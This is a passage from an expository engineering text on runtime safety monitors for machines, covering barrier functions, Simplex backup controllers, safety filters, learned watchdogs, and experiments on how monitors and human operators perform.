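A watchdog that only warns must act sooner than any of these. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car moving at 20 m/s covers another 30 metres before braking, so the warning has to come at 59 metres. Because the warning comes earlier, more of the hazards it reports will pass without the driver needing to act.

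### Finding the edge of the safe set

Engineers often describe a safe set with a single function, h, that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. For the car, leaving out the brake delay, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/16

where d is the distance to the obstacle. It measures how much room the car has to spare.

Checking every possible journey would be impossible, but a theorem Mitio Nagumo published in 1942 makes it unnecessary. It is enough to check that at each point on the edge of the set, some available command keeps h from falling. If the car brakes with deceleration a, h changes at the rate v(a/8 − 1). Full braking, with a equal to 8, makes this rate zero, so the set passes the test. Any gentler braking at the edge takes the car out of the set.

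Few machines have a safe set that can be written as a one-line formula. A general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, calculates for every state how far the machine can stay from failure under the best possible control. It finds the largest safe set, but *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the computation required on a grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the machine. At 100 grid points per quantity, the car's distance and speed require 10,000 points. Wang and colleagues use a model of a car on a race track with five quantities (two for position, then heading, speed and turning rate), which would require ten billion.

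For large systems, Wang and colleagues prefer neural networks that approximate h. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) applies the idea to constraints that are hard to write as equations. But *Physical AI* warns that an approximation can weaken the guarantee. A watchdog with a learned h gets its estimate of danger from training, though it may look model-based because it tests an inequality.

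Instead of mapping the whole set, the watchdog can simulate the escape manoeuvre from the current state at each moment and check that the path is clear and ends somewhere known to be safe. Auto GCAS works this way. Hobbs and colleagues favour this method for complex machines and changing surroundings, because engineers need only update the simulation. But the method is sensitive to error, since small mistakes in the model grow as the forecast gets longer.

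### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture replaces the primary control's command when that command would lead out of the safe set. It repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The primary control proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the next state of the process under that command.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the command goes through unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller sends its own command.

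The process starts in the safe set. Every command that passes the check keeps it there, and engineers design the backup controller to keep it there when a command fails the check. The process therefore stays safe whatever the primary controller does.

The prediction in step 2 matters because the monitor checks only at intervals. At 20 m/s, with a check every 0.1 seconds, the car moves 2 metres between checks. Suppose it needs 29 metres to stop and is 30 metres from the obstacle. It still has room to stop, but by the next check it would be only 28 metres away, so the backup has to brake now.

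Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a computer proof assistant to verify the general argument for drones. They treat the primary control as a black box and assume only limits such as its top speed. An engineer must then prove three things about each design. The drone must start in an acceptable state. Between two checks, the primary control must be unable to cause harm or take the drone beyond the point where the backup can cope. The backup must keep the drone safe for as long as it runs, whatever the state in which it takes over.

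In one of their examples, two drones fly towards each other and the backup moves one of them sideways. It must take over when the gap shrinks to

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

Here D is the required separation, V is the top speed, τ is the longest time between checks, and the square root is the time needed to move sideways by D at acceleration A. With D at 50 metres, V at 20 m/s, A at 4 m/s² and a check every half second, the backup must start at 270 metres. Checking every two seconds raises this to 330 metres. The proof also requires τ to be shorter than the sideways manoeuvre, which takes 5 seconds with these figures. Slagel and colleagues needed a similar limit in another example, where one drone follows another, and discovered this only while working through the proof.

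Switching to the backup too early wastes the primary controller's abilities. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* derives the switching rule automatically from a function like h and applies it to neural networks that control small power grids. In simulation, the backup took over on average only a few control steps before a violation would have occurred.

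Simplex normally requires engineers to verify the backup controller in advance, which is difficult for machines with complicated motion. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement, so the backup controller can be a neural network. At each step, the backup controller generates an escape plan that begins with the primary controller's command and ends in a permanently safe condition, such as a car parked at the roadside. A checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the machine follows the plan stored at an earlier step.

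Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe however badly both controllers behave, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the checker is correct. In their simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks acting alone caused a collision, while the same networks with the checker kept the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. This makes the method useful for putting machine learning inside a watchdog, because nobody has to trust the learned part. But the method depends on an accurate model of what will happen under each plan, so it helps less with the pedestrian at the kerb, whose next move is uncertain.

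Designers must also decide when the backup should hand control back. If it does so as soon as the danger test clears, a driver who keeps pressing the accelerator will feel the car repeatedly brake and release. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such *chatter* wears out parts and makes the ride unpleasant. A *latched* watchdog avoids this by staying in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person inspecting the machine.

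### Making the smallest change

A *safety filter* in the narrower sense adjusts the primary control's command instead of replacing it. It reads the state of the machine and the desired command, u_des, then solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all commands u that the machine can carry out,

subject to ḣ(x, u) + κh(x) ≥ 0

The first line selects the permitted command closest to the desired one. In the second, x is the state, ḣ is the rate at which h would change under command u, and κ is a positive number that the designers choose. The constraint lets h fall no faster than κ times its current value. The process can approach the edge of the safe set only more and more slowly, and it cannot cross it.

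For the car, again without the brake delay, the constraint works out as

braking ≥ 8(1 − κh/v)

For a car travelling at 20 m/s with κ equal to 1 per second, the filter requires no braking at 45 metres from the obstacle, but it prevents the driver from accelerating. If the car were still travelling at 20 m/s, the filter would require braking of 4 m/s² at 35 metres and the full 8 m/s² at 25 metres. It does not intervene if the driver is already braking harder than it requires. A larger κ makes the intervention later and more abrupt. With κ equal to 4, the filter would require no braking until 30 metres, and the required braking would then rise from zero to full force within 5 metres.

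The command must directly affect the rate of change of h. If an engineer sets h equal to the distance d, its rate of change is −v, which the brakes cannot change instantly. The constraint then doesn't contain the command, so the filter has nothing to adjust.

*Physical AI* lists what else a filter needs: up-to-date estimates of the machine's state with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can perform, and a fallback for when the minimisation has no solution. For the car, there is no solution once h is negative, because the formula then requires more than 8 m/s². The obvious fallback is to brake as hard as possible. The survey also describes *predictive* filters, which search for the closest command that still leaves a workable escape path.

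Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering in simulations of a simple moving object. Both methods kept the object within similar limits, although the filters were slightly more cautious. The filters intervened more smoothly but generally needed more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) prefers Simplex for machines with limited computing power and lists chatter as a fault of filters. The disagreement may partly be about terminology, since Wang and colleagues use "safety filter" for both mechanisms and attribute the chatter to switching.

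### When a backup is unsuitable

Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a watchdog if a simple controller could do the whole job, or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. The extra parts can fail, need their own tests, and give attackers another way in.

Processes with no safe state within reach, such as flight, pose a more basic problem. Control theory can treat a repeating path as a safe state, so an aircraft can escape into a circle clear of obstacles. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, a spacecraft drifts around another on an ellipse with its engines off, so it never runs out of fuel. A circling aircraft eventually will. Mehmood and colleagues suggest circling to give people time to intervene, so the protection is temporary and someone else must work out how to land.

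If the safe set is empty or the process has already left it, a watchdog cannot guarantee that it will prevent harm, but it may still reduce the harm. The car that starts braking at 30 m/s, 40 metres from the obstacle, hits it with about 40 percent of its original kinetic energy. The action that does the least damage may differ from the one that heads back towards the safe set, so designers need a separate plan for these cases.

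An available manoeuvre can also be the wrong one. If a robot is physically connected to another machine, a sudden escape may damage both. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs with an additional monitor that blocks the backup in such conditions. If that monitor wrongly detects a connection, it can cause a miss by blocking a backup that is needed.

### Machine-learning outputs in a verified watchdog

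Designers traditionally keep the outputs of unverified learned software out of the watchdog that monitors it, because of the risk of common-cause failure. *Synergistic Simplex* attributes this rule to safety certification standards, citing ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aviation software. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to a hierarchy of AI agents, reports a similar expectation from an assessment for the US nuclear regulator, that physics-based models will be used in roles that matter for safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also relies on a verified backup controller, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

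The rule can make a watchdog crude. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, guards a self-driving car's neural network with a conventional obstacle detector that uses lidar, a laser scanner. Geometry guarantees that the detector finds any obstacle taller than a certain height, which increases with distance. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle, the watchdog stops the car. But the detector cannot tell where the lanes are, so the watchdog also stops the car for vehicles parked in the next lane.

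*Synergistic Simplex* lets the watchdog use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The watchdog brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those farther away. The watchdog can also alert the car's planning software to an obstacle the network missed, and brakes only if the new plan fails its safety check.

The paper's central theorem concerns *independent* functions, such as lane detection and obstacle detection, where neither feeds into the other, even indirectly. If obstacle detection fails while lane detection works, the probability that the failure leads to an unsafe driving decision is zero, as in the earlier design. Another theorem rules out using anything that feeds the obstacle detector, such as shared image processing, because one fault there could corrupt both the detector and its watchdog.

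These results assume that every obstacle is stationary or moving away from the car, that the sensors and brakes work, and that the lidar detector stays within its verified limits.

The theorem offers no such protection if lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault alone causes an unsafe decision, f₂ the same for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault corrupts the watchdog. When both faults are present, the probabilities of an unsafe decision are:

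| Design | Formula | With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No watchdog | f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) | 55% |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) | 32.5% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 10% |

With these invented values, the new design gives up half of the earlier watchdog's protection. How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail at once, which the theorem does not cover. A car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, as the paper argues, but it would still be better off stopping for an obstacle than misplacing it in the next lane. Functions that look independent in a wiring diagram can still have the covariance described in reliability theory. In the main tests, both outputs came from a single driving network that used the same camera and lidar, so glare or an unusual road could plausibly make both wrong.

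The tests ran in a driving simulator, in clear weather and without traffic. The researchers made the network miss a parked obstacle by replaying the driving commands it had given on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the network alone crashed in all ten runs, while both watchdogs stopped the car every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, but the car finished its route in only one of ten runs under Perception Simplex and seven of ten under the new design. In a separate simulator, the link back to the planner let the car complete 29 of 39 runs.

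This is good evidence that the new design makes fewer unnecessary stops, but it provides little evidence about the added risk, because the researchers assumed correct lane detection throughout. The design also lets a learned lane estimate cancel a stop, which is more dangerous than letting it add one. If a learned output could only add braking, every verified stop would remain in place, and the network's errors would mostly cause unnecessary braking.

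### A learned watchdog first, a hardwired one last

Layered designs use that difference. The factory truck described earlier cannot exceed 5 m/s, and its hardwired scanner triggers the brakes when anything comes within 3 metres. If a worker steps out of a side aisle 2 metres ahead, the scanner reacts at once, but the truck needs 2.6 metres to stop and hits the worker at 3 m/s.

A learned watchdog with a camera could slow the truck to 2 m/s when it predicts that someone will step out. At that speed the truck can stop in 0.65 metres, and the worker is safe. If the watchdog misses, the truck is still doing 5 m/s, and the scanner protects people as well as it did before. The learned layer therefore improves coverage in the cases that the scanner cannot handle. A hundred false activations of four seconds each would take up less than seven minutes of a shift.

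The benefit depends on setting the last layer as though the learned one did not exist. Suppose the designers assume the truck will already have slowed, and reduce the scanner's limit to 1 metre to avoid needless stops. If the learned watchdog misses the worker, the truck covers that metre before the brakes respond and hits the worker at full speed.

The learned layer also needs limited authority. It should be unable to block or delay the scanner, and it should take only mild actions, such as slowing down, since a swerve could take the truck out of the safe set. Using a camera for one layer and a scanner for the other removes one shared cause of failure. The hydrogen design for ships follows the same order but lacks this separation.

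Larger machines may need more layers of monitoring and backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone with separate monitors and backups for stability, guidance, route and mission. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* points to designs with several levels of backup, which don't have to use the most cautious response for every problem.

Several watchdogs can also give conflicting commands. A drone about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace may be unable to obey two separate watchdogs. One approach deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and accepts that the drone may cross the boundary while it climbs. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues say that developing one takes much more time and money. The priority is easier to settle on the factory truck, which stops whenever the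 scanner commands it to, whatever the learned watchdog predicts.

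## Simulation and laboratory tests of watchdogs

Engineers can estimate the accident rate by multiplying how often the watchdog is needed by the chance that it fails. This estimate is reliable only if the chance of failure stays the same when the primary control changes. If it does, they can measure that chance once and then improve the primary control without measuring it again. Simulation is a good way to check this because a computer can run the same emergency with and without the watchdog.

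### A better driver and a less useful watchdog

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested a watchdog on a simulated car. A neural network learned to drive through a virtual town by trial and error, and the researchers saved a copy of it at five stages of training. The watchdog stayed the same throughout. It was model-based and used no machine learning. It tracked objects ahead with a lidar, calculated the braking distance from their relative speed, and triggered the emergency brakes.

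Each of the five drivers attempted 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. A trip ended when the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed each trip with the watchdog on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier, needless stop could have changed the trip so that the hazard never arose.

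The table compares the second stage of training with the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with the watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

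With twice the vehicles, the better driver crashed 26 percent less often on its own but 18 percent more often with the watchdog.

Over 1,000 km of that traffic, the stage 2 driver would crash 690 times without the watchdog, which prevents about 518 of those crashes and leaves 172. The stage 5 driver would crash 510 times without the watchdog, which prevents 306 and leaves 204. Training therefore removed many hazards that the watchdog could already handle. That alone would have lowered coverage but kept the remaining crashes at 172. The rise to 204 means that the later driver also got into more situations where the watchdog fails to prevent a crash.

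Each driver could crash at most 600 times at each traffic level, so chance could easily explain the 4 percent rise in light traffic. But crashes with the watchdog rose at all four levels, by 13 percent on average, and the fall in coverage is much too large to be chance. An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it was the same at stage 5 would have underestimated the crash rate by 39 percent. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the driver and the watchdog together after every change to the learned part. This requirement removes much of the apparent convenience of separating the two.

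The watchdog made every version of the car safer, and training helped overall. Between the first stage and the fifth, crashes with the watchdog fell by 16 to 45 percent, depending on the traffic.

The experiment has two main limits, both acknowledged in the paper. First, the driver was very immature. Even at stage 5, it crashed about every 3.4 km in light traffic when it drove alone, and a driver good enough for real roads might produce a quite different mix of hazards. Second, the watchdog could not cause a crash, whereas a real car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. This matters because the watchdog raised false alerts in 0.4 to 1 percent of safe time steps, or an average of two to six a minute at ten steps a second. A car that braked so often would be unacceptable, and a less sensitive watchdog would probably have had lower coverage.

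Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can happen and do not claim that it is common. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a more mature driver. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) comes closest, applying one model-based watchdog to several controllers in a racing environment. The share of commands the watchdog labelled safe varied a lot between controllers, so the number of demands depended on the primary controller, but the safe-action counts do not show how coverage changed.

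### When the driver is a person

The arithmetic is the same whether a network or a person is driving. Suppose a new forklift driver causes 100 hazards a year. Eighty are slow approaches to a shelf, of which the watchdog stops 95 percent, and 20 are fast approaches, of which it stops half. That leaves 14 accidents a year, so the watchdog's coverage, the share of hazards it stops, is 86 percent. With practice, the driver makes only 10 slow approaches a year but still makes 20 fast ones. Coverage falls to 65 percent, which makes the watchdog look worse, even though accidents fall to 10.5 a year.

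Now suppose the driver also becomes more confident and takes corners faster, so the fast approaches rise to 30. Hazards total only 40, but there will be 15 or 16 accidents, more than in the first year.

The watchdog should therefore stop a smaller share of hazards whenever practice removes the easy ones first, which seems likely for people too. Accidents would rise only if skilled people also took risks that beginners do not, and the simulation cannot show whether they do. Unlike the simulated driver, people know the watchdog is there and may rely on it. A direct test would put beginners and experts in the same driving simulator with the same watchdog and compare the share of hazards it stops for each group.

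### A simple backup behind a learned controller

A watchdog's coverage depends on the primary control only if the watchdog handles some kinds of hazard better than others. A watchdog that could handle every kind would have the same coverage whoever was driving, and one of the two machines that Nesti and colleagues built comes close to this.

In that machine, a small neural network balances a pendulum upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. A model-based watchdog combines the two angles and their speeds into a single index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which a simple backup controller can recover. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control only when the index drops below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. The edge of the region depends on the machine and the backup controller, so retraining the network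 does not move it.

When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard enough, the watchdog switched controllers and the backup restored the balance. The team also used simulation to check states along the edge of the region, varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, and found no sign that the region was too large. They left out a step the theory calls for, predicting the next state before allowing a command, because the computer didn't have time for it. They say this never caused trouble in their experiments, probably because they had drawn the region cautiously.

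The watchdog checked the pendulum every 2 milliseconds. The network's commands took up to 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, just within the 4-millisecond limit. The backup can also take over if a command is late.

The second machine, a rover that drives itself along a corridor, has a hardwired watchdog that measures the distance to the nearest object in three directions. As the rover gets closer to an object, the watchdog limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a person confirms that it may continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within one lidar cycle, or 100 milliseconds. The rover would travel 30 centimetres in that time at its top speed of about 3 m/s. The team recorded no misses or false activations, but they do not say how many times the watchdog had to act, so this is weak evidence about rare failures.

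The rover also shows how a watchdog can depend on the primary control. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, and generous side limits would have caused many needless stops. The team chose tighter ones, which they considered adequate because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. The watchdog slowed it in the bends, and it finished the course without a collision. But the attack had broken the 1 m/s assumption behind the side limits, and the team would need to check them again for an even faster controller.

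### Rare hazards and scarce data

The watchdogs for the pendulum and the rover need no examples of accidents, because their designers could define the danger with an equation or a distance. A learned watchdog needs data about danger for training, and these data are scarce because dangerous situations are rare.

Suppose a plant records the pressure in its gas tank every second for ten years and has one surge a year, each lasting a minute. Of its 315 million readings, only 600 come from surges, and those 600 describe just ten events. If the engineers train a model on eight surges and test it on the other two, a perfect result means only that it detected two surges. Overall accuracy would not show whether the model can detect surges, because a model that always answered "safe" would be right more than 99.999 percent of the time.

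*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examined how machine learning fits the main safety standard for car electronics, pointed out that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases. Collecting more ordinary data does not change the proportion of these cases.

Engineers can try to make up for the missing examples by having the watchdog flag anything unfamiliar. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as a pedestrian in winter clothes when the training pictures came from summer, an overturned truck, or a dog on the road when the network has no category for dogs. But the paper warns that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe. A watchdog that reacts only to unfamiliarity will therefore produce false activations when the network reads an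 unfamiliar picture correctly, and will miss the errors the network makes on familiar ones.

The next three tests each address the shortage of data in a different way. In each, the primary system is itself a neural network, so the results are better evidence of how well learned watchdogs detect trouble than of how much safety they would add to a conventional machine or a human operator.

### Artificial haze on road signs

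One remedy is to create bad conditions artificially. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) started with 4,110 small photographs of German speed-limit signs and a neural network that read 98 percent of them correctly. They applied every combination of five haze levels and five blur levels, with zero as one of the levels for each, to produce 25 sets of photographs, or 102,750 images in all.

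They then measured the network's accuracy on each set. It was right at least 70 percent of the time on 15 sets, which they labelled as fit for normal driving. It scored between 40 and 70 percent on seven sets, which they labelled as requiring a lower speed, and below 40 percent on the other three, which they labelled as requiring the car to stop driving itself. A second neural network, the watchdog, learned to predict the label from a single image and was right 92 percent of the time.

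Always answering "normal" would have scored 60 percent on this test. Each label also describes a whole set of images, so a watchdog that got every label right could still approve normal driving in haze where the sign reader was wrong three times in ten. The test images had the same artificial haze and blur as the training images. The researchers shuffled the images before dividing them, so the watchdog may have been tested on different versions of photographs it had trained on. The experiment shows that a network can learn to grade familiar kinds of damage, but it does not test graffiti, snow or anything else the designers left out.

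Accuracy also counts a missed danger and a needless warning as equal errors. Vardal and colleagues note that moving the 70 and 40 percent boundaries would change the balance between the two. The watchdog judged each image separately, so the experiment did not measure delay. The researchers suggest waiting for several bad images before warning.

### Unfamiliar images during landing

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed measures that separate the two kinds of error. *Safety gain* measures the danger the watchdog removes, *residual hazard* the danger that remains, and *availability cost* the useful operation lost to needless interventions.

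The April 2026 study of camera-based landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used these measures to compare three watchdogs for a network that finds the runway in an image. The first is hardwired and checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within fixed limits for a normal approach. The second uses simple statistics. It measures four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edge detail, and rejects the image if any of them is outside the usual range in the training pictures. The third is learned and checks values inside the runway network for patterns unlike those that accompanied correct answers in training.

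The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images by a strict standard for locating the runway. The first three numeric columns in the table are shares of all images.

| Watchdog | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
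| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the watchdogs caught almost half of the errors. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, makes this result look much weaker. Since the network was wrong on a fifth of the images, a watchdog that rejected images at random would be right a fifth of the time. The first two watchdogs barely did better than that, and only the third was clearly better than chance.

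The position check enforces the conditions for which engineers designed the system and is not expected to predict individual errors. The image check is also meant for damaged images, which the researchers tested separately by adding fog, noise, blur and extra brightness. On these images it caught far more errors, often by rejecting nearly every image. With light noise, for example, the network was wrong on 32 percent of images. The image check caught all of those errors, but it rejected 99.8 percent of all images. With medium frosted blur, which distorts an image as frosted glass would, it caught fewer than one error in six.

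The learned watchdog was the best of the three on ordinary images but did badly on damaged ones. Under the heaviest noise, the runway network was wrong on 82 percent of images, and the watchdog caught only about one error in 17. The watchdog reads values from inside the network it is supposed to check, so the noise that causes the network's errors also distorts the watchdog's input, which makes this a common-cause failure. The study recommends checking the image first and using the internal check only on images that pass.

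The study argues that a high rejection rate is acceptable for damaged images because such images are rare. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the aircraft can use in place of the camera. Fog may last for a whole approach, so the watchdog could reject one image after another when the pilots can see least. Losing the camera is tolerable if they have another reliable guide to the runway or can abandon the landing. The study tested the watchdog on single images and did not measure how long it would take to recognise a problem during a real approach.

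### A robot arm and the time needed to be sure

Delay is central to an October 2026 experiment in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, by Cao, Wu and colleagues. A neural network controlled a simulated robot arm by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. Its three tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. The arm was supposed to stay inside a box-shaped workspace. If the watchdog raised an alarm, the arm stopped and its brakes locked.

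The watchdog has a learned part and a statistical part. The learned part is a function, B, that gives each state of the robot a danger score. The score is at least 1 outside the box and ideally close to zero in ordinary operation. For each task, the researchers trained B on 20 runs without faults and 120 artificial unsafe states. B takes 134 numbers as input, including the positions and speeds of the joints and the positions of the objects. The simulator supplies these exactly, but a real robot would have to estimate many of them.

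If B is a valid guide to safety, its value should not rise on average from one moment to the next. The statistical part tests this by placing imaginary bets that it will rise. It starts with a stake M of 1, and after each step it calculates

new M = M × (1 + λδ)

where δ is the change in B and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the change is known. The bet grows when B has been rising steadily and drops to zero when it has been falling. If B does not in fact rise on average, no way of betting can make M grow on average, and the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 10 percent, the watchdog raises an alarm when M reaches 10.

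This rule limits false alarms without requiring examples of past failures, but it delays the alarm. If every step multiplied M by 1.2, the alarm would come after 13 steps, or 0.65 seconds at the robot's 20 steps a second. The calculation takes less than half a millisecond per step, so a faster computer would hardly shorten the delay.

The researchers tested the watchdog on six faults that it had not been trained on. Four turned the robot's sideways commands in the wrong direction, and two pushed the hand with a constant force. The arm left the box in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the automatic stop, and in 19 with it. There were no alarms in 30 runs without a fault, but so few runs cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

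Those results used a threshold that makes early alarms easier. The researchers repeated the runs with stricter ones.

| Alarm threshold for M | Faulty runs with an alarm | Runs that left the box despite the stop | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts near 3.7 and rises to 10 | 137 | 19 | 77% |
| Always 10 | 131 | 40 | 52% |
| Starts near 546 and falls to 10 | 63 | 65 | 22% |

The number of alarms hardly changes between the first two rows, but the number of exits doubles. The watchdog still detected most of the same faults, but too late to stop the arm inside the box. Counting alarms alone would have made the two settings look almost equal. The earlier alarms come with a weaker theoretical guarantee, because the limit on false alarms rises from 10 percent of runs to about 27 percent.

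Even the most sensitive setting missed fast failures. With a strong push in the drawer task, or reversed or nearly reversed commands in the bowl task, the arm could leave the box within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before M had grown enough. With the strong push, 7 of the 20 runs that would have left the box still did so.

The median warning time hides this problem because it covers only exits that followed an alarm. It was 52 steps with the most sensitive threshold and 64 with the constant one. A stricter threshold cannot give an earlier alarm, so the median rose because some of the exits with the shortest warnings no longer had an alarm before them and dropped out of the calculation. A fair measure of delay has to include failures that came without a warning.

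False activations are harder to count. With a gentle push, the arm never left the box in 30 runs, but the watchdog stopped it in 15 of them, so the robot completed 10 tasks instead of 12. Under the other faults, the robot completed no tasks even without the stop, so stopping it did not reduce the number completed. In a separate simulation of a simple moving system with added disturbances, the watchdog raised an alarm in 47 percent of a million runs, although the system never left the safe region. Cao and colleagues do not regard such alarms as errors, because the watchdog is designed to detect that B no longer fits the machine's behaviour. An operator whose machine stopped for no visible reason would consider them false activations.

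Correcting the primary control achieved more than stopping it. When the researchers used recordings of faulty runs to correct the network's commands, the number of runs that left the box fell from 83 to 1, and completed tasks rose from 12 to 101. For failures too fast for the statistical test to catch, a hardwired limit just inside the edge of the box could serve as the last layer, like the scanner on the factory truck.

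## Experiments on how people respond to automated warnings

The robot arm's watchdog could lock the brakes by itself, but many watchdogs can only warn, so their coverage also depends on how the person who receives the warning responds. If a detector catches 99 percent of hazards and the operator responds correctly to 90 percent of its alarms, coverage is about 89 percent, and a perfect detector would raise it only to 90 percent.

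A script generated most of the warnings in the experiments below, so researchers could set exactly how often the alarm was wrong. The results therefore describe how people respond to warnings, and they should apply roughly to any watchdog with the same error rates. However, a learned watchdog's mistakes would follow patterns that its users might come to recognise, and scripted random errors cannot show whether recognising them helps.

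### Compliance and reliance

*Compliance* means acting on an alarm, and *reliance* means relaxing or attending to something else while the alarm is silent. In theory, each depends on a different kind of error. False alarms reduce compliance because people trust the alarm less and respond slowly or not at all. Misses reduce reliance because people no longer trust the silence, so they keep checking the process themselves and have less attention for other work.

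In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this theory on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a button if its needle left the permitted range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alert, and a second heard a spoken alert that was always correct. A third group's spoken alert caught every failure but also gave 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alerts were right in 60 percent of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

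| Alert | Average response time, all failures | Response time after a correct alert | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Misses did not reduce compliance: when an alert that sometimes missed failures sounded, students responded as fast as those with a perfect alert. Students whose alert gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to correct alerts, apparently because they checked the gauge before pressing the button. They still wrongly reported a failure after about a third of the false alarms.

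Contrary to the theory, students with the false-alarm-prone alert steered the ball worse than the perfect-alert group even while the alert was silent. The false alarms had therefore damaged reliance as well, even though this alert never missed and the students had no reason to watch the gauge during silence. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are obvious at once while misses may go unnoticed, and that annoyed users stop distinguishing between the two and regard the device as unreliable. Each group had only seven or eight students, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

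Later work supports a looser version of the theory. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled earlier experiments and found that when the share of alarms that were real rose by 10 percentage points, people complied without checking about 7 points more often. When the share of silences that were safe rose by 10 points, people relied on silence without checking about 9 points more often. In his own experiment, 125 people used feedback after every trial to adjust their responses to alarms and to silences separately.

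Few operators get such feedback. At the earlier rate of one hazard in 100,000 checks, a watchdog that misses half of all hazards will miss one only about every 200,000 checks, so its users have almost no chance to discover how poor it is, though they will hear every false alarm. Laboratory studies with a failure in every second trial probably exaggerate how quickly people learn from misses to be careful.

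What people say about errors can also differ from what they do. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* cites research indicating that false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do, which is a reason to set a pill-checking system to flag too much. This fits poorly with the students' behaviour, but trust predicts compliance only weakly. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on automated advice, the correlation between the two was 0.45, which leaves about 80 percent of the variation in compliance unexplained. A survey in which users say they don't mind false alarms therefore cannot establish that they will respond to the next real one.

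### How good must a warning be to help?

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments and found that when an alert was less than about 70 percent reliable, people did worse on average than with no alert at all. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* puts the threshold at around 75 percent and adds that people may keep depending on a less reliable alert even when they would do better to ignore it.

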